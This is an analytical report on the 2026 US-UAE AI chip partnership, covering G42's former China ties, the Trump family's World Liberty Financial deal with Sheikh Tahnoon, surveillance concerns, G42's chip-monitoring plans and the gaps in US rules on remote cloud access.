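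US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, announced a joint US-UAE military AI unit, Task Force Talon Synapse, on 28 July 2026. About 20 American and Emirati specialists in AI, data and cybersecurity are to work in Abu Dhabi, using AI to support intelligence, protect critical infrastructure and monitor regional security (CENTCOM, 2026).

The UAE agreed to host the unit and supply some of its staff. CENTCOM announced "an agreement" to establish it, but a spokesman told DefenseScoop that the two sides still had to complete a memorandum of understanding, which they hoped to sign in the following weeks. It is unclear whether they have signed it or whether the unit has formally started work.

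A former senior US defence official, speaking anonymously to DefenseScoop, suspected that the announcement might be more of a signal than the start of something useful. The official thought the United States would benefit from access to Emirati data and intelligence, but asked what the UAE would get in return. The official also asked how much classified information the partners could share, who would approve it, and how they would protect the unit's networks from Iranian cyberattacks.

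The task force is separate from the partnership, but Sheikh Tahnoon links the two. As national security adviser, he discussed the idea of the task force with CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, in 2025. He also regards adopting AI as a national responsibility, according to *US Central Command, UAE to launch artifical intelligence task force* (Stassis, 2026). He chairs G42, the company with the most to gain if American officials come to see the UAE as a military partner in AI.

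Ten governments signed the **San Francisco Declaration** on 15 November 2026 at a Pax Silica retreat that Helberg had convened. They agreed to protect sensitive technologies jointly against illicit transfer and unauthorised access, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). This aim makes the declaration the closest of the three to the work of the March meeting. Besides chips, its definition of sensitive technology includes software, materials, components, technical knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks.

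The UAE agreed to coordinate with the other nine signatories on these matters, and the ten plan five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. The UAE did not accept legal obligations like those in a treaty, and any specific measure depends on later decisions by each government. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the signatories also did not specify how they would carry out their commitments. The UAE could meet the declaration's terms without changing how G42 screens its customers.

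Signing still had a political downside. The ten governments did not name China, but they referred to economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised technology transfers, which are standard American complaints about Beijing. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the AI supply chain. The UAE was also in a fairly small group, as Pax Silica's founding declaration had 25 signatories by August, according to *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington. A government that wanted to stay equally close to both powers would probably not have signed.

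The signatories also use the term "Collaborative Sovereignty" to describe staying sovereign while aligning with Washington. *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (Israel National News, 2026) explains it as working together to safeguard each country's technology while relying less on outside suppliers. Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, said that no country builds real technological sovereignty in isolation. For the UAE, this means relying more on the United States to reduce its dependence on countries outside the group. That may be a sensible trade, but it leaves the UAE just as exposed to a change of policy in Washington.

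### Where the aims differ

Both governments want American chips running in Abu Dhabi, and so far they have cooperated without settling what each expects in the longer term.

The two governments have opposite interests in how permanent the UAE's access should be. The United States gains influence from being able to refuse access, so it has reason to keep it conditional. The UAE is investing in buildings and power plants that will last for decades, so it wants access that no future administration can easily withdraw. This is why Emirati officials care so much about predictable licensing, and why American officials can sincerely call their promise "ironclad" while still attaching a condition to it.

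They also differ over G42. The US presents the Gulf as a way to extend the reach of American companies. The UAE wants a national company with its own chips, models and foreign customers. As G42 grows, it may compete with the American cloud providers that are now its partners. Washington could limit that competition by favouring US operators when it allocates chips, as it did in October 2025 when it excluded G42 from the first licences.

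The two governments differ most over China. Helberg and Soliman see shutting China out of the Gulf's AI as a large part of the partnership's purpose. The UAE avoids Chinese technology in its most advanced data centres in exchange for American chips, and has an interest in conceding no more than it must. The two governments can leave this difference unresolved as long as Washington's demands cover only data centres. Some members of Congress already want to go further, and objected to the July easing because of China's influence in the UAE, DefenseScoop reported.

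## Why critics object to sending the chips

Democrats in Congress have led the criticism of the partnership since 2025, but distrust of G42, much of it over China, is older and was shared by both parties.

### Chips or computing power could reach China

American chips in Abu Dhabi could end up serving China. Someone could ship them to a Chinese buyer, or a Chinese company could rent them over the internet, perhaps through a subsidiary registered in a third country.

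Critics fear that Beijing could obtain the Abu Dhabi campus's computing power by renting it, according to Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, an analysis in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio. Mattone puts the site's eventual capacity at 2.5 million processors. Smuggling would be hard to hide at such a site because Nvidia's current systems come in racks that weigh more than a tonne each, and an inspector can count them. The 35,000 chips that G42 received permission to buy in November 2025 would fill several hundred racks. A count would not reveal renting, which leaves every rack in place.

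Even limited Chinese access to the chips would matter to China. If Chinese customers rented 10,000 Nvidia chips, a tenth of what Reuters' sources expected G42 to receive each year, they would get about as much computing power as 30,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs provide, by SemiAnalysis's ratio. That is 15% of the maximum number of AI chips that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, thought Huawei could make in 2025.

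US officials have also worried that a gap in the rules let Chinese firms buy servers with Blackwell-class chips through overseas subsidiaries, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. TNW does not connect any of those purchases to the UAE.

Critics object to G42 itself mostly because of its past links to China. Mattone writes that G42 used to build its data centres with Huawei equipment, and that its investment arm, 42XFund, held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US national security officials had warned G42 about its Chinese links. Mike Gallagher, then the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department that G42 had "active relationships with blacklisted entities", including Huawei and the Beijing Genomics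 Institute, Space War reported. G42 replied that global technology companies routinely had such partners. The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods.

In response, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers because "we cannot work with both sides", as Fortune (2023) recounted. Microsoft's investment followed in April 2024. Tarun Chhabra, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, later called that deal a positive development because it had pushed Huawei out, according to Fortune (2024). Accounts differ on how much of the Huawei equipment G42 had removed by then. TNW writes that G42 had already removed it, while Chavez says the removal had only begun.

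The sale of G42's Chinese investments was less of a break than it sounded. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024) reports that Xiao said in February that the company had already divested all of them. That summer Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, took over 42XFund, which still held stakes in ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and Lunate, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Abu Dhabi’s Lunate takes over G42’s China fund*, so the shares stayed within his business empire even though Xiao could truthfully say that G42 no longer owned them. A promise about G42's ties to China may therefore not cover the sheikh's other companies, although a stake in ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to American chips.

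According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported a graver allegation in October 2025. US intelligence agencies had reportedly learned in 2022 that G42 gave Huawei technology that extended the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, described the technology as flight software that the Chinese military eventually used. G42 called the accusation false and defamatory.

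The public cannot check this report, because it relies on unnamed people describing secret intelligence. It also concerns software rather than AI chips, and the alleged transfer took place before G42 promised to break with its Chinese suppliers. Senate Banking Democrats describe what G42 passed on as American technology, whereas Middle East Eye calls it G42's. If G42 developed the software itself, US export controls might not have applied to it. But if the report is accurate, G42, which Sheikh Tahnoon and Xiao still run, helped China's military improve its weapons.

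Helberg responded to critics for the administration at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in February 2026. The fullest account is *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), posted by the crypto exchange MEXC and apparently taken from AGBI, a Gulf business news outlet. When a Democratic congresswoman asked about G42's former ties to China, Helberg replied that, to the best of his knowledge, the company had severed them. He said US officials had done "very thorough due diligence" and that the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" to correct problems when Washington raised them.

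Helberg's statement to Congress is fairly thin evidence. It is qualified with "to the best of his knowledge," and the account does not specify the steps or who verified them. Helberg was also promoting the partnership at the time. But he had access to intelligence that outsiders don't, and making a false statement to Congress would have been risky for him.

G42 argues that it has earned the chips. A spokesperson told Semafor in October 2025 that its security rules offered "verifiable assurance against diversion or misuse", and the company had obtained some Nvidia chips under licence during the Biden administration. TNW reported that Thani Al Zeyoudi, the UAE's trade minister, has dismissed the claim that chip exports to the Gulf open a route to China.

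Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, remained unconvinced after BIS eased the controls. In a letter to Lutnick on 19 August (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026), they wrote that the Commerce Department had offered no evidence that the UAE had fully ended its technology cooperation with China, and asked which changes in Emirati conduct had persuaded the department.

Neither their letter nor the Senate Democrats' June report cites a case of AI chips going from the UAE to China. This is only mildly reassuring, because G42 had little time to misuse chips it got permission to buy in late 2025, and outsiders would struggle to spot a rental arrangement. The history is a good reason to demand proof of who uses the chips, but it does not show that G42 is diverting them now.

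### The Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon

Other critics doubt that the administration judged those risks impartially, because the president's family had taken money from G42's chairman.

Donald Trump and his sons launched a cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial, in September 2024. Their co-founders included Steve Witkoff, whom Trump named Middle East envoy after the election, and Witkoff's sons. The following account comes from Senate Banking Democrats, who drew largely on the Wall Street Journal. Witkoff then travelled to the UAE for a crypto conference and met Sheikh Tahnoon. About a week after the trip, people associated with the sheikh set up two companies called Aryam Investment 1, one in Delaware and one in Abu Dhabi. On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Aryam agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty. Trump family entities reportedly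 received at least $187 million up front, and the Witkoff family at least $31 million.

The purchase also gave G42 executives roles at World Liberty. The two associates of Sheikh Tahnoon who signed the deal hold senior posts at G42, according to Fortune (2026). Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive became its chief strategic adviser while keeping his G42 job. So G42 was seeking export licences from the Trump administration after its chief executive had joined the board of a Trump family company.

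In a second transaction, in May 2025, MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon controls, invested $2 billion in Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives for the tokens and keeps the interest. At a 4% return, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, and Bloomberg estimated the Trump family's share of that at about $30 million. MGX's investment was in Binance, although The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation described it as an investment in World Liberty. The two governments announced the AI partnership two weeks after the transaction.

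The public learned of the 49% stake only on 31 January 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. By then the Commerce Department had authorised G42's first chips under the partnership.

Critics argue that a president whose family business is partly owned by a foreign official has a private reason to please that official, even if no bribe is proven, and that voters cannot tell how much this influenced any decision. *Conflict Coin*, a report by the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, calls the partnership a "massive conflict of interest" in foreign policy. It also raises the Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause, which bars federal officeholders from taking payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. The clause would be difficult to apply because Sheikh Tahnoon is both a senior official and a private investor, and a court would have to decide in which role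 he bought the stake.

At the February hearing, Democrats asked Helberg about Aryam's purchase and its timing, shortly before Trump returned to office and months before the chip approvals. He praised the UAE as an important partner and investor, then said the suggestion of improper conduct depended on the idea that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, "which is totally not true because we want to export AI chips".

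Some evidence supports Helberg's answer. The administration scrapped the Biden-era caps for every country subject to them, not only the UAE, and G42 had won licences before World Liberty sold the stake. The first licences under the partnership came nine months after the sale and went to American companies, not G42. If Sheikh Tahnoon had simply bought the chips with his investment, he would probably have expected G42 to get some of those licences.

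But a general wish to export chips does not determine how many G42 should get, how soon, or on what conditions, and a private interest could have influenced those decisions. National security officials had tried to stop the deal, according to a Democratic statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 5 February. The secrecy of the stake made matters worse, because officials reviewing G42's applications may not have known about it.

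The Trump family and the White House deny any connection. Trump said on 2 February that he did not know about the sale and that his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). The White House said his children manage his assets in a trust and that there are "no conflicts of interest" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A World Liberty spokesman said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the sale (Atlanta Black Star, 2026), and Donald Trump Jr. said the sale had nothing to do with AI chips (Gizmodo). The trust addresses only part of the complaint, because even if Trump does not run the company, he knows his family owns much of it and can benefit from its success.

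The sequence of events does not prove an exchange of money for chips. Proof would require more direct evidence, such as a record of someone discussing the two deals together or an official's testimony that the White House had intervened for G42. Mattone notes that World Liberty's token later lost 90% of its value, but if Emirati investors overpaid, they could have done so to gain influence or because they misjudged a fashionable asset.

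Some of the criticism also overstates the case. Senate Banking Democrats count ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investment, but one is the repeal of the AI diffusion rule, which applied worldwide, and another is G42's own announcement of a security programme. *Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal* (2026), from Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office, refers to a May 2025 decision to "approve" the export of 500,000 chips, but the agreement reached that month was only preliminary.

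### Inquiries into the World Liberty deal

Democrats have asked many questions about the purchase, but as the minority party in 2026 they could not force anyone to answer. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, demanded records from World Liberty in February. This was Khanna's own request, although the headline of The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal* (2026) suggested an inquiry by the whole House. He also wrote to the US attorney for Delaware about the matter, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). On 12 February Kamlager-Dove asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate.

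In a June request published by the Senate Banking Committee, Democratic senators called for administration officials to testify under oath about what they knew of the payments and when. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren said newly revealed figures showed that Trump had made $263 million in connection with the deal (Warren, 2026).

Kessler gave the most specific testimony so far in a hearing that month. Kamlager-Dove asked whether he or Lutnick had discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty's representatives or the president's family. Kessler said he had not, but did not answer for Lutnick. In their August letter, she and Meeks asked Lutnick the same question. They also asked whether the White House had requested the easing and whether the Departments of State, Energy and Defense had agreed to it, and gave him until 2 September to reply.

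TNW noted after the July easing that no one had been found to have acted improperly. That could change once Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and gain subpoena power. Kamlager-Dove has said she will open an investigation as chair of the subcommittee that covers export controls. Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House Oversight Committee, wrote to 12 people close to Trump in November about planned investigations, according to CBS News' *Top Oversight Democrat sends letters to 12 people close to Trump* (2026). He told one of them, Eric Trump, to preserve records about World Liberty. That letter, published by House Oversight Democrats (2026), does not name the UAE, so it is unclear how prominent the chip deal will be in Garcia's inquiry.

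### Control by a foreign, undemocratic government

Some critics object to putting so much computing power in a state run by hereditary rulers, where residents cannot vote the government out. They would object even if no chip or rented computing time ever reached China and the Trump family had no money at stake. Senate Banking Democrats cite a Reuters description of the deal as making the UAE "a third power center in global AI competition", alongside the United States and China.

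Critics are concerned about AI models as well as chips. Training a model produces a set of numbers, called weights, that anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run. To serve customers from Abu Dhabi, an American company would normally have to keep a working copy of the weights there. Encryption can protect them, but the people who control the data center have opportunities to steal them that a distant hacker lacks, and a stolen copy can't be recalled. The UAE government is so closely tied to G42 that it would hardly be a neutral protector of the weights in a dispute.

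As evidence about surveillance, the Senate Democrats point to the past of Xiao, G42's chief executive. According to New York Times reporting they cite, he previously ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as a spying tool. The Emirati government reportedly used the app to follow users' movements and conversations.

The critics' other main example is the accusation that the UAE has armed the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group fighting in Sudan's civil war. The UAE denies this. In May 2025 the State Department approved a $1.4 billion arms sale to the UAE despite objections in Congress on these grounds. Meeks and Sara Jacobs, another House Democrat, introduced resolutions to block such sales. The accusation is relevant to how far Washington should trust Emirati assurances, but it is weak evidence of what the UAE would do with AI chips.

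Supporters reply that the United States will have more influence over Emirati AI if it supplies the technology. Chavez argues that the Gulf deals could let Washington shape international AI rules by building governance and technical safeguards into the data centres. American companies can also keep their most valuable models in the United States if they distrust the site.

The known safeguards address the concern about China reasonably well, but do little about surveillance. They are meant to keep unauthorised foreigners away from the chips, and do not obviously restrict what the Emirati state may do with them. The published framework sets no limits on surveillance. Mattone notes that the July 2026 rule even lets Emirati government bodies, including the armed forces and the defence ministry, receive advanced chips without a licence. An Emirati agency could probably use an American-made system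 to monitor residents without breaking any of the partnership's published terms.

Refusing the chips would not necessarily stop the UAE from surveilling its residents. The country has only about 11 million people, and a government can run face recognition or search intercepted messages on far less hardware than a 5-gigawatt campus holds, including Chinese hardware. The chips would matter more if the state wanted advanced models to read and summarise nearly everything its residents write. Keeping American technology out of such a system is a goal in itself, but export controls alone would do little to protect the residents.

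G42 executives have discussed selling a majority of the company to American firms, TNW reported, citing Bloomberg. A sale could change who directs G42's managers, but the data centres would still be in the UAE and subject to its laws.

Human rights have received less attention than China in the congressional debate over chips. Kamlager-Dove and Meeks asked Lutnick six sets of questions about the July easing, and none was about surveillance or how Emirati agencies would use the technology.

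### Stopping the exports or tightening the terms

The Democratic senators behind the 5 February statement want the administration to reverse the deal because they regard G42 as a possible channel to China and the approval as corrupt. Stricter audits would not satisfy them, since an audit in Abu Dhabi would not show why US officials approved the sale.

Others want more proof or a slower pace. FDD called for delay rather than a permanent ban, arguing that the missile allegation should "throw sand in the gears" of AI exports to the Gulf. Chavez supports building safeguards into the deals. Gallagher's earlier complaint was about G42 in particular, and restricting that company would still have let Washington license American cloud firms in the UAE.

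Kamlager-Dove and Meeks are closer to this second group in their August letter, although they also suspect political influence. They asked for the evidence behind the easing of controls, including any dissent from other departments, and for the text of any agreements with the UAE on export controls or diversion. They did not call for an end to all chip exports to the UAE.

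## Can monitoring show who uses the chips?

G42 and its supporters among US officials respond to fears of chip diversion mainly by pointing to monitoring. Monitoring can show fairly reliably where the chips are, but showing who rents them and what for is much harder. G42 has promised a system that would show all three. The system was still a pilot in the latest public description, and no outsider appears to have published a test of it.

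### Microsoft's agreement with G42

The first formal safeguards came from a business deal, Microsoft's investment in G42 in April 2024, which was accompanied by a binding security agreement called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which only consulted the US and UAE governments. Microsoft (2024) said the agreement governs how the companies comply with US and international rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. According to the UAE Embassy, US lawmakers and national security officials had direct input into its standards.

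The deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used the technology, TNW reported. Microsoft has good reason to audit carefully, since it would have to answer to US authorities if the technology leaked. But it also owns part of G42 and has a seat on its board, and it benefits when G42 gets more chips.

It is unclear how far the audit rights extend. Microsoft's announcement referred to the two companies' "joint international infrastructure", which may not include a data hall where G42 runs Nvidia chips for customers unconnected to Microsoft.

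In September 2024, G42 said the companies were carrying out the agreement with "support and oversight" from both governments. Neither company appears to have published the agreement or the results of any audit under it.

### Inside the Regulated Technology Environment

In February 2026 G42 listed the main parts of the Regulated Technology Environment, its security rules for controlled American chips. They are limits on who can enter the building or log in, staff screening, continuous monitoring and logging, and the separation of controlled systems from others. G42 said these controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the American security catalogue that a trade newsletter linked to the March meeting.

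Semafor described G42's security measures in more detail in October 2025. G42 uses only hardware from Western countries, to avoid hidden access for China. It encrypts the computing systems to a US federal standard and keeps them physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, so that an intruder who takes over a cooling controller can't use it to reach the servers. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It also collects data on everything that happens inside, including changes in computing load that might mean a customer is building a very large AI model.

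These are sensible measures against theft and hacking, but most of them do little about a customer who signs a contract, pays the bill and logs in normally. Only the screening and the data on computing load would help with such a customer, and G42 handles both.

CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre, where G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that the security controls matched typical US commercial standards. The researchers found no evidence against this, but they questioned whether commercial-grade controls in either country would withstand future attacks by states. A tour is useful evidence that the locks and guards exist, but it can't show whether G42 has turned away the customers it should have.

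Public statements about oversight of G42 are vague. When the United States approved G42's chip purchases in November 2025, the company described the programme as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. That could mean that BIS inspected the sites or only reviewed documents. In a May 2026 speech published by the UAE Embassy, Ambassador Al Otaiba spoke of "active oversight by both governments" without describing what the overseers do. Sheikh Tahnoon is both the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, so the UAE's oversight of the company is not very independent.

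People at G42 have moved between designing the controls and running the business the controls apply to. Alex Trafton, who led the programme's implementation, is now head of security at Core42, the G42 subsidiary that rents out computing power, according to AI Infra Summit's *Alex Trafton*. This is a normal career move and probably means that Core42 understands the rules well, but it is also a reason to want an outside auditor.

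### The common operating picture

The common operating picture is G42's response to the complaint that outsiders have to take its word. The military uses the term for a single view of a situation that several headquarters share. G42 announced on 23 February 2026 that its version would give "continuous, verifiable visibility" into where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised.

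G42 also plans to track computing work at the level of tokens, the units of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads and writes. Helberg told Congress the next day that the system would use "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" and called it a pilot for a possible wider model (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He stressed that it was voluntary, so G42 could presumably change or abandon it without breaking US rules, unless a licence or another agreement requires it.

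Such a system can use cryptography in two ways. A chip can hold a secret key and sign messages with it, so that the recipient knows which chip sent them. Software can also link records by putting a fingerprint of each record into the next one. If someone later deletes or alters a record, the fingerprints no longer match.

A cryptographic log can be tamper-proof and still contain false entries. If Core42 records a front company as the customer, the log will preserve the wrong name. The log also doesn't show that every chip was connected to it. G42 has not publicly explained which methods it will use or how it will deal with these problems.

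Middle East AI News' *G42 announces assurance framework project for Pax Silica* presented the system as an alternative to periodic audits. Continuous data can capture activity that an annual inspection might miss. But the data would come from G42's own equipment, so someone would still have to check that it was accurate and complete.

Public statements don't make clear how far the system has progressed. In November 2025 G42 said the chip approvals built on "a common operating picture developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration". This suggests the system already existed, but G42 may have meant only a shared understanding. In February 2026 the company announced its "intent to develop and implement" the system. TNW wrote that G42 had built the monitoring that month, but G42's announcement does not support this. In April the State Department said that G42 and its US partners were "exploring"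 the idea.

By August the UAE Embassy had written on its website that G42 was "piloting" the system. On the same page, it claimed that the system tracks every token and workload. A pilot can't support that claim, since it may cover only one cluster or a few customers. There appears to be no later public report on the system's status. As of early December 2026, G42 has probably tried some version of it, but there is no public evidence that it covers all the American chips the company holds.

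It is also unclear who would see the results. Helberg spoke of American policymakers, while the embassy referred to "US partners", which could mean companies. G42 promised "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities", which could mean a live data feed to Washington or a meeting every few months.

Some of G42's customers will not want the US to monitor their work. In September 2026 Core42 and the UAE Cyber Security Council agreed to develop a cloud for the Emirati government's secret and top-secret work, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026). Semafor traces G42's secure systems partly to Emirati worries about the US Cloud Act of 2018, which can require American technology companies to hand over customer data held abroad. The UAE is unlikely to let another government read the activity logs of its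 classified cloud. If that cloud uses American chips, the two governments will need either an exemption from monitoring or a way for the US to check the chips without seeing the work.

### A worked example: renting 1,000 chips

The National (2024) reported that Core42 announced in October 2024 that it would offer computing power from Nvidia H100 chips in the UAE to customers who own no hardware. Core42 also sells to international customers through the Emirati telecoms company e&, according to Telecompaper's *E& UAE and Core42 offer Sovereign AI Compute*.

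Suppose a company registered in Singapore asks to rent 1,000 H100s for 30 days to train a language model. A Chinese technology company owns the Singapore company through a holding company in a third country.

**Before the rental starts**, Core42 can check the customer's name and directors against US lists of restricted organisations, but in this case it finds nothing. To discover the Chinese parent, it has to trace the ownership through the holding company, whose home country may not publish company owners. It will probably have to rely on documents from the customer. If the company buys through a reseller, Core42 also needs to know who the reseller's customer is.

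G42 promises in its published plans to verify "authorized end-use", and Helberg mentioned checks on end users. Neither explained how far up the chain of owners the checks go, or what share of Chinese ownership would disqualify a customer. This is the biggest gap in the public description, because the rest of the monitoring depends on identifying the customer correctly.

When the customer logs in, Core42 can confirm that the user has the right password and security key, but it can't easily tell whether the Singapore company is doing its own work or has resold the computing time to someone else. A monitor would also need to know who the customer's customers are, or at least have a contract that forbids resale and a way to enforce it.

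Every chip stays in Abu Dhabi while the job runs, so a location check is accurate all month but provides no information about the Chinese parent company.

Core42 can measure fairly well how much computing a customer does. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 1,000 chips would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days, roughly three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Core42 could therefore tell from the computing load that the customer could be training a substantial model, but not whether the model was for customer service or military planning.

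Tracking tokens may not help much here. If a customer sends questions to a model that Core42 runs, Core42 can count the tokens going in and out and link them to an account. But the Singapore company has rented machines to run its own software, and the tokens exist only inside its programs. To count them, Core42 would have to install monitoring software in the customer's system or require the customer to report them. Many customers would object, since they rent secure machines partly to keep their data and models private. Token counts also measure only volume, so Core42 couldn't use them to tell legal text from malicious code.

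An inspector could go further and ask the customer for copies of the model saved at different points in training, then re-run a short stretch to check that the training led from one copy to the next. This would be much stronger evidence about the work, but the inspector would need the customer's model and data, as well as spare computing power. G42 has not announced any such check.

At the end of the rental, the company downloads the trained model. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. If a monitor discovers the company's Chinese owner a week later, Core42 can close the account but can't recover the model. The checks before the rental therefore matter more than any record made during it.

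The system G42 describes would track the chips' location well. If it works as promised, it would also do reasonably well at identifying direct customers and measuring how much computing they use. It is much less clear whether it would reveal hidden owners, resale or the purpose of the work.

### How US law treats remote access

The Singapore company might not be breaking US export rules. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports and transfers of chips, and a rental doesn't move them. According to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, BIS has published opinions since 2009 that its powers do not extend to cloud services as such.

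As of 30 July 2026, US rules did not generally stop a data centre from renting chips to a customer in a country that could not receive the chips themselves, according to *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) by the law firm Freshfields. But remote access to controlled technical information can count as an export, and Americans may need a licence to support certain activities, wherever the chips are.

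Helberg said the common operating picture would show that nobody was accessing the clusters in ways that go "against American export control rules". If those rules allow a Chinese company to rent the chips, the system could accurately show no violations while the company was using them, which would not satisfy critics worried about China.

The US government can close this gap for particular chips by attaching conditions to a licence, as it did in 2024 for the facility that Microsoft was to operate. The November 2025 approval for G42 came with security and reporting requirements, but the public does not know whether they forbid rentals to companies with Chinese owners. A licence's conditions apply only to chips shipped under it. Since July 2026, G42 has been able to buy some chips without a licence, so any limits on renting out those chips would have to come from other rules or agreements.

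Congress is considering a broader fix, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access as it controls exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on its version by the end of July. In a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025), the bill's sponsors argue that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access.

The two versions would treat the Singapore company differently. The House bill covers remote access by any foreign person and lets BIS decide whom to restrict. The Senate bill covers governments, companies and people tied to a short list of countries, including China. It links a company to a country by where the company is located or headquartered, so a subsidiary that is actually run from Singapore might not be covered even if its parent is Chinese.

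The Senate bill also covers only the rental of basic computing infrastructure. IAPS points out that a Chinese company could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform, where the cloud provider looks after the machines and the customer supplies the data and instructions. IAPS wants the Senate to include those platforms. Based on reports of how much computing power China rents abroad, it estimates that rentals could add about 60% to the country's access to advanced AI computing in 2026. The figure covers rentals worldwide and is not evidence of Chinese use in the UAE.

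A weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would help when an honest provider notices something odd, but not when a provider misses it or stays silent to keep the customer.

The law may have changed somewhat since July. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would implement new American rules on remote access to cloud computing, according to Radar Digital's *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls* (2026). Radar Digital did not identify the rules, so it is unclear whether they would apply to Core42's customers.

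### Evidence from outside G42

The technology for checking a chip's location is fairly well understood. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reported that Nvidia's software infers location from how long the chip takes to answer a message over the network, and does not use GPS.

Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Abu Dhabi within three milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 600 kilometres round trip, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. The nearest part of China is more than 2,300 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a reply from there would take at least 23 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip has not gone to China, as long as nobody has copied its secret key. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip has moved, because congestion or an indirect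 route can also cause delays.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements in a proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the requirements were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, but the company's later actions support his account.

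Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company announced it in December 2025, and Tom's Hardware noted that this would limit its use against smugglers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the software compulsory for specialist AI cloud providers based outside the United States. The software already covers more than 100,000 chips, and BIS can use its records in audits. Core42 seems to be such a provider, though neither company has publicly confirmed that the requirement applies to it.

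If it does apply, Nvidia, an American company, would have its own evidence of where G42's chips are, which would be a real improvement on taking G42's word for it. But Nvidia is not neutral, because it earns money from every chip it sells to Abu Dhabi.

The Chip Security Act, as drafted, would accept inspections, network signals or a company's own statement as ways to track a chip's location. A company's statement is the weakest of these. The act is one of three chip bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, and Congress was still weighing legislation on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

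There is much less evidence that anyone can reliably identify the final user. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation over possible diversion of chips. Its internal documents recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia AI equipment in 2024 and 2025, including deals with a subsidiary of Alibaba. Radar Digital reported that the documents do not identify the users of all that computing power or prove that the equipment reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the case does not involve G42. But it suggests that a monitor in Washington will need more than a list of Core42's direct customers, because even a company's own records can leave the final users unclear.

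US officials may know more about G42 than they have published. A Wall Street Journal account retold by The Jerusalem Post described an American working under diplomatic cover in Abu Dhabi who examined G42's leadership, partnerships and security practices. Such intelligence could reveal a hidden owner that an automated system would miss, but the public cannot judge its quality.

### What an outside audit would have to show

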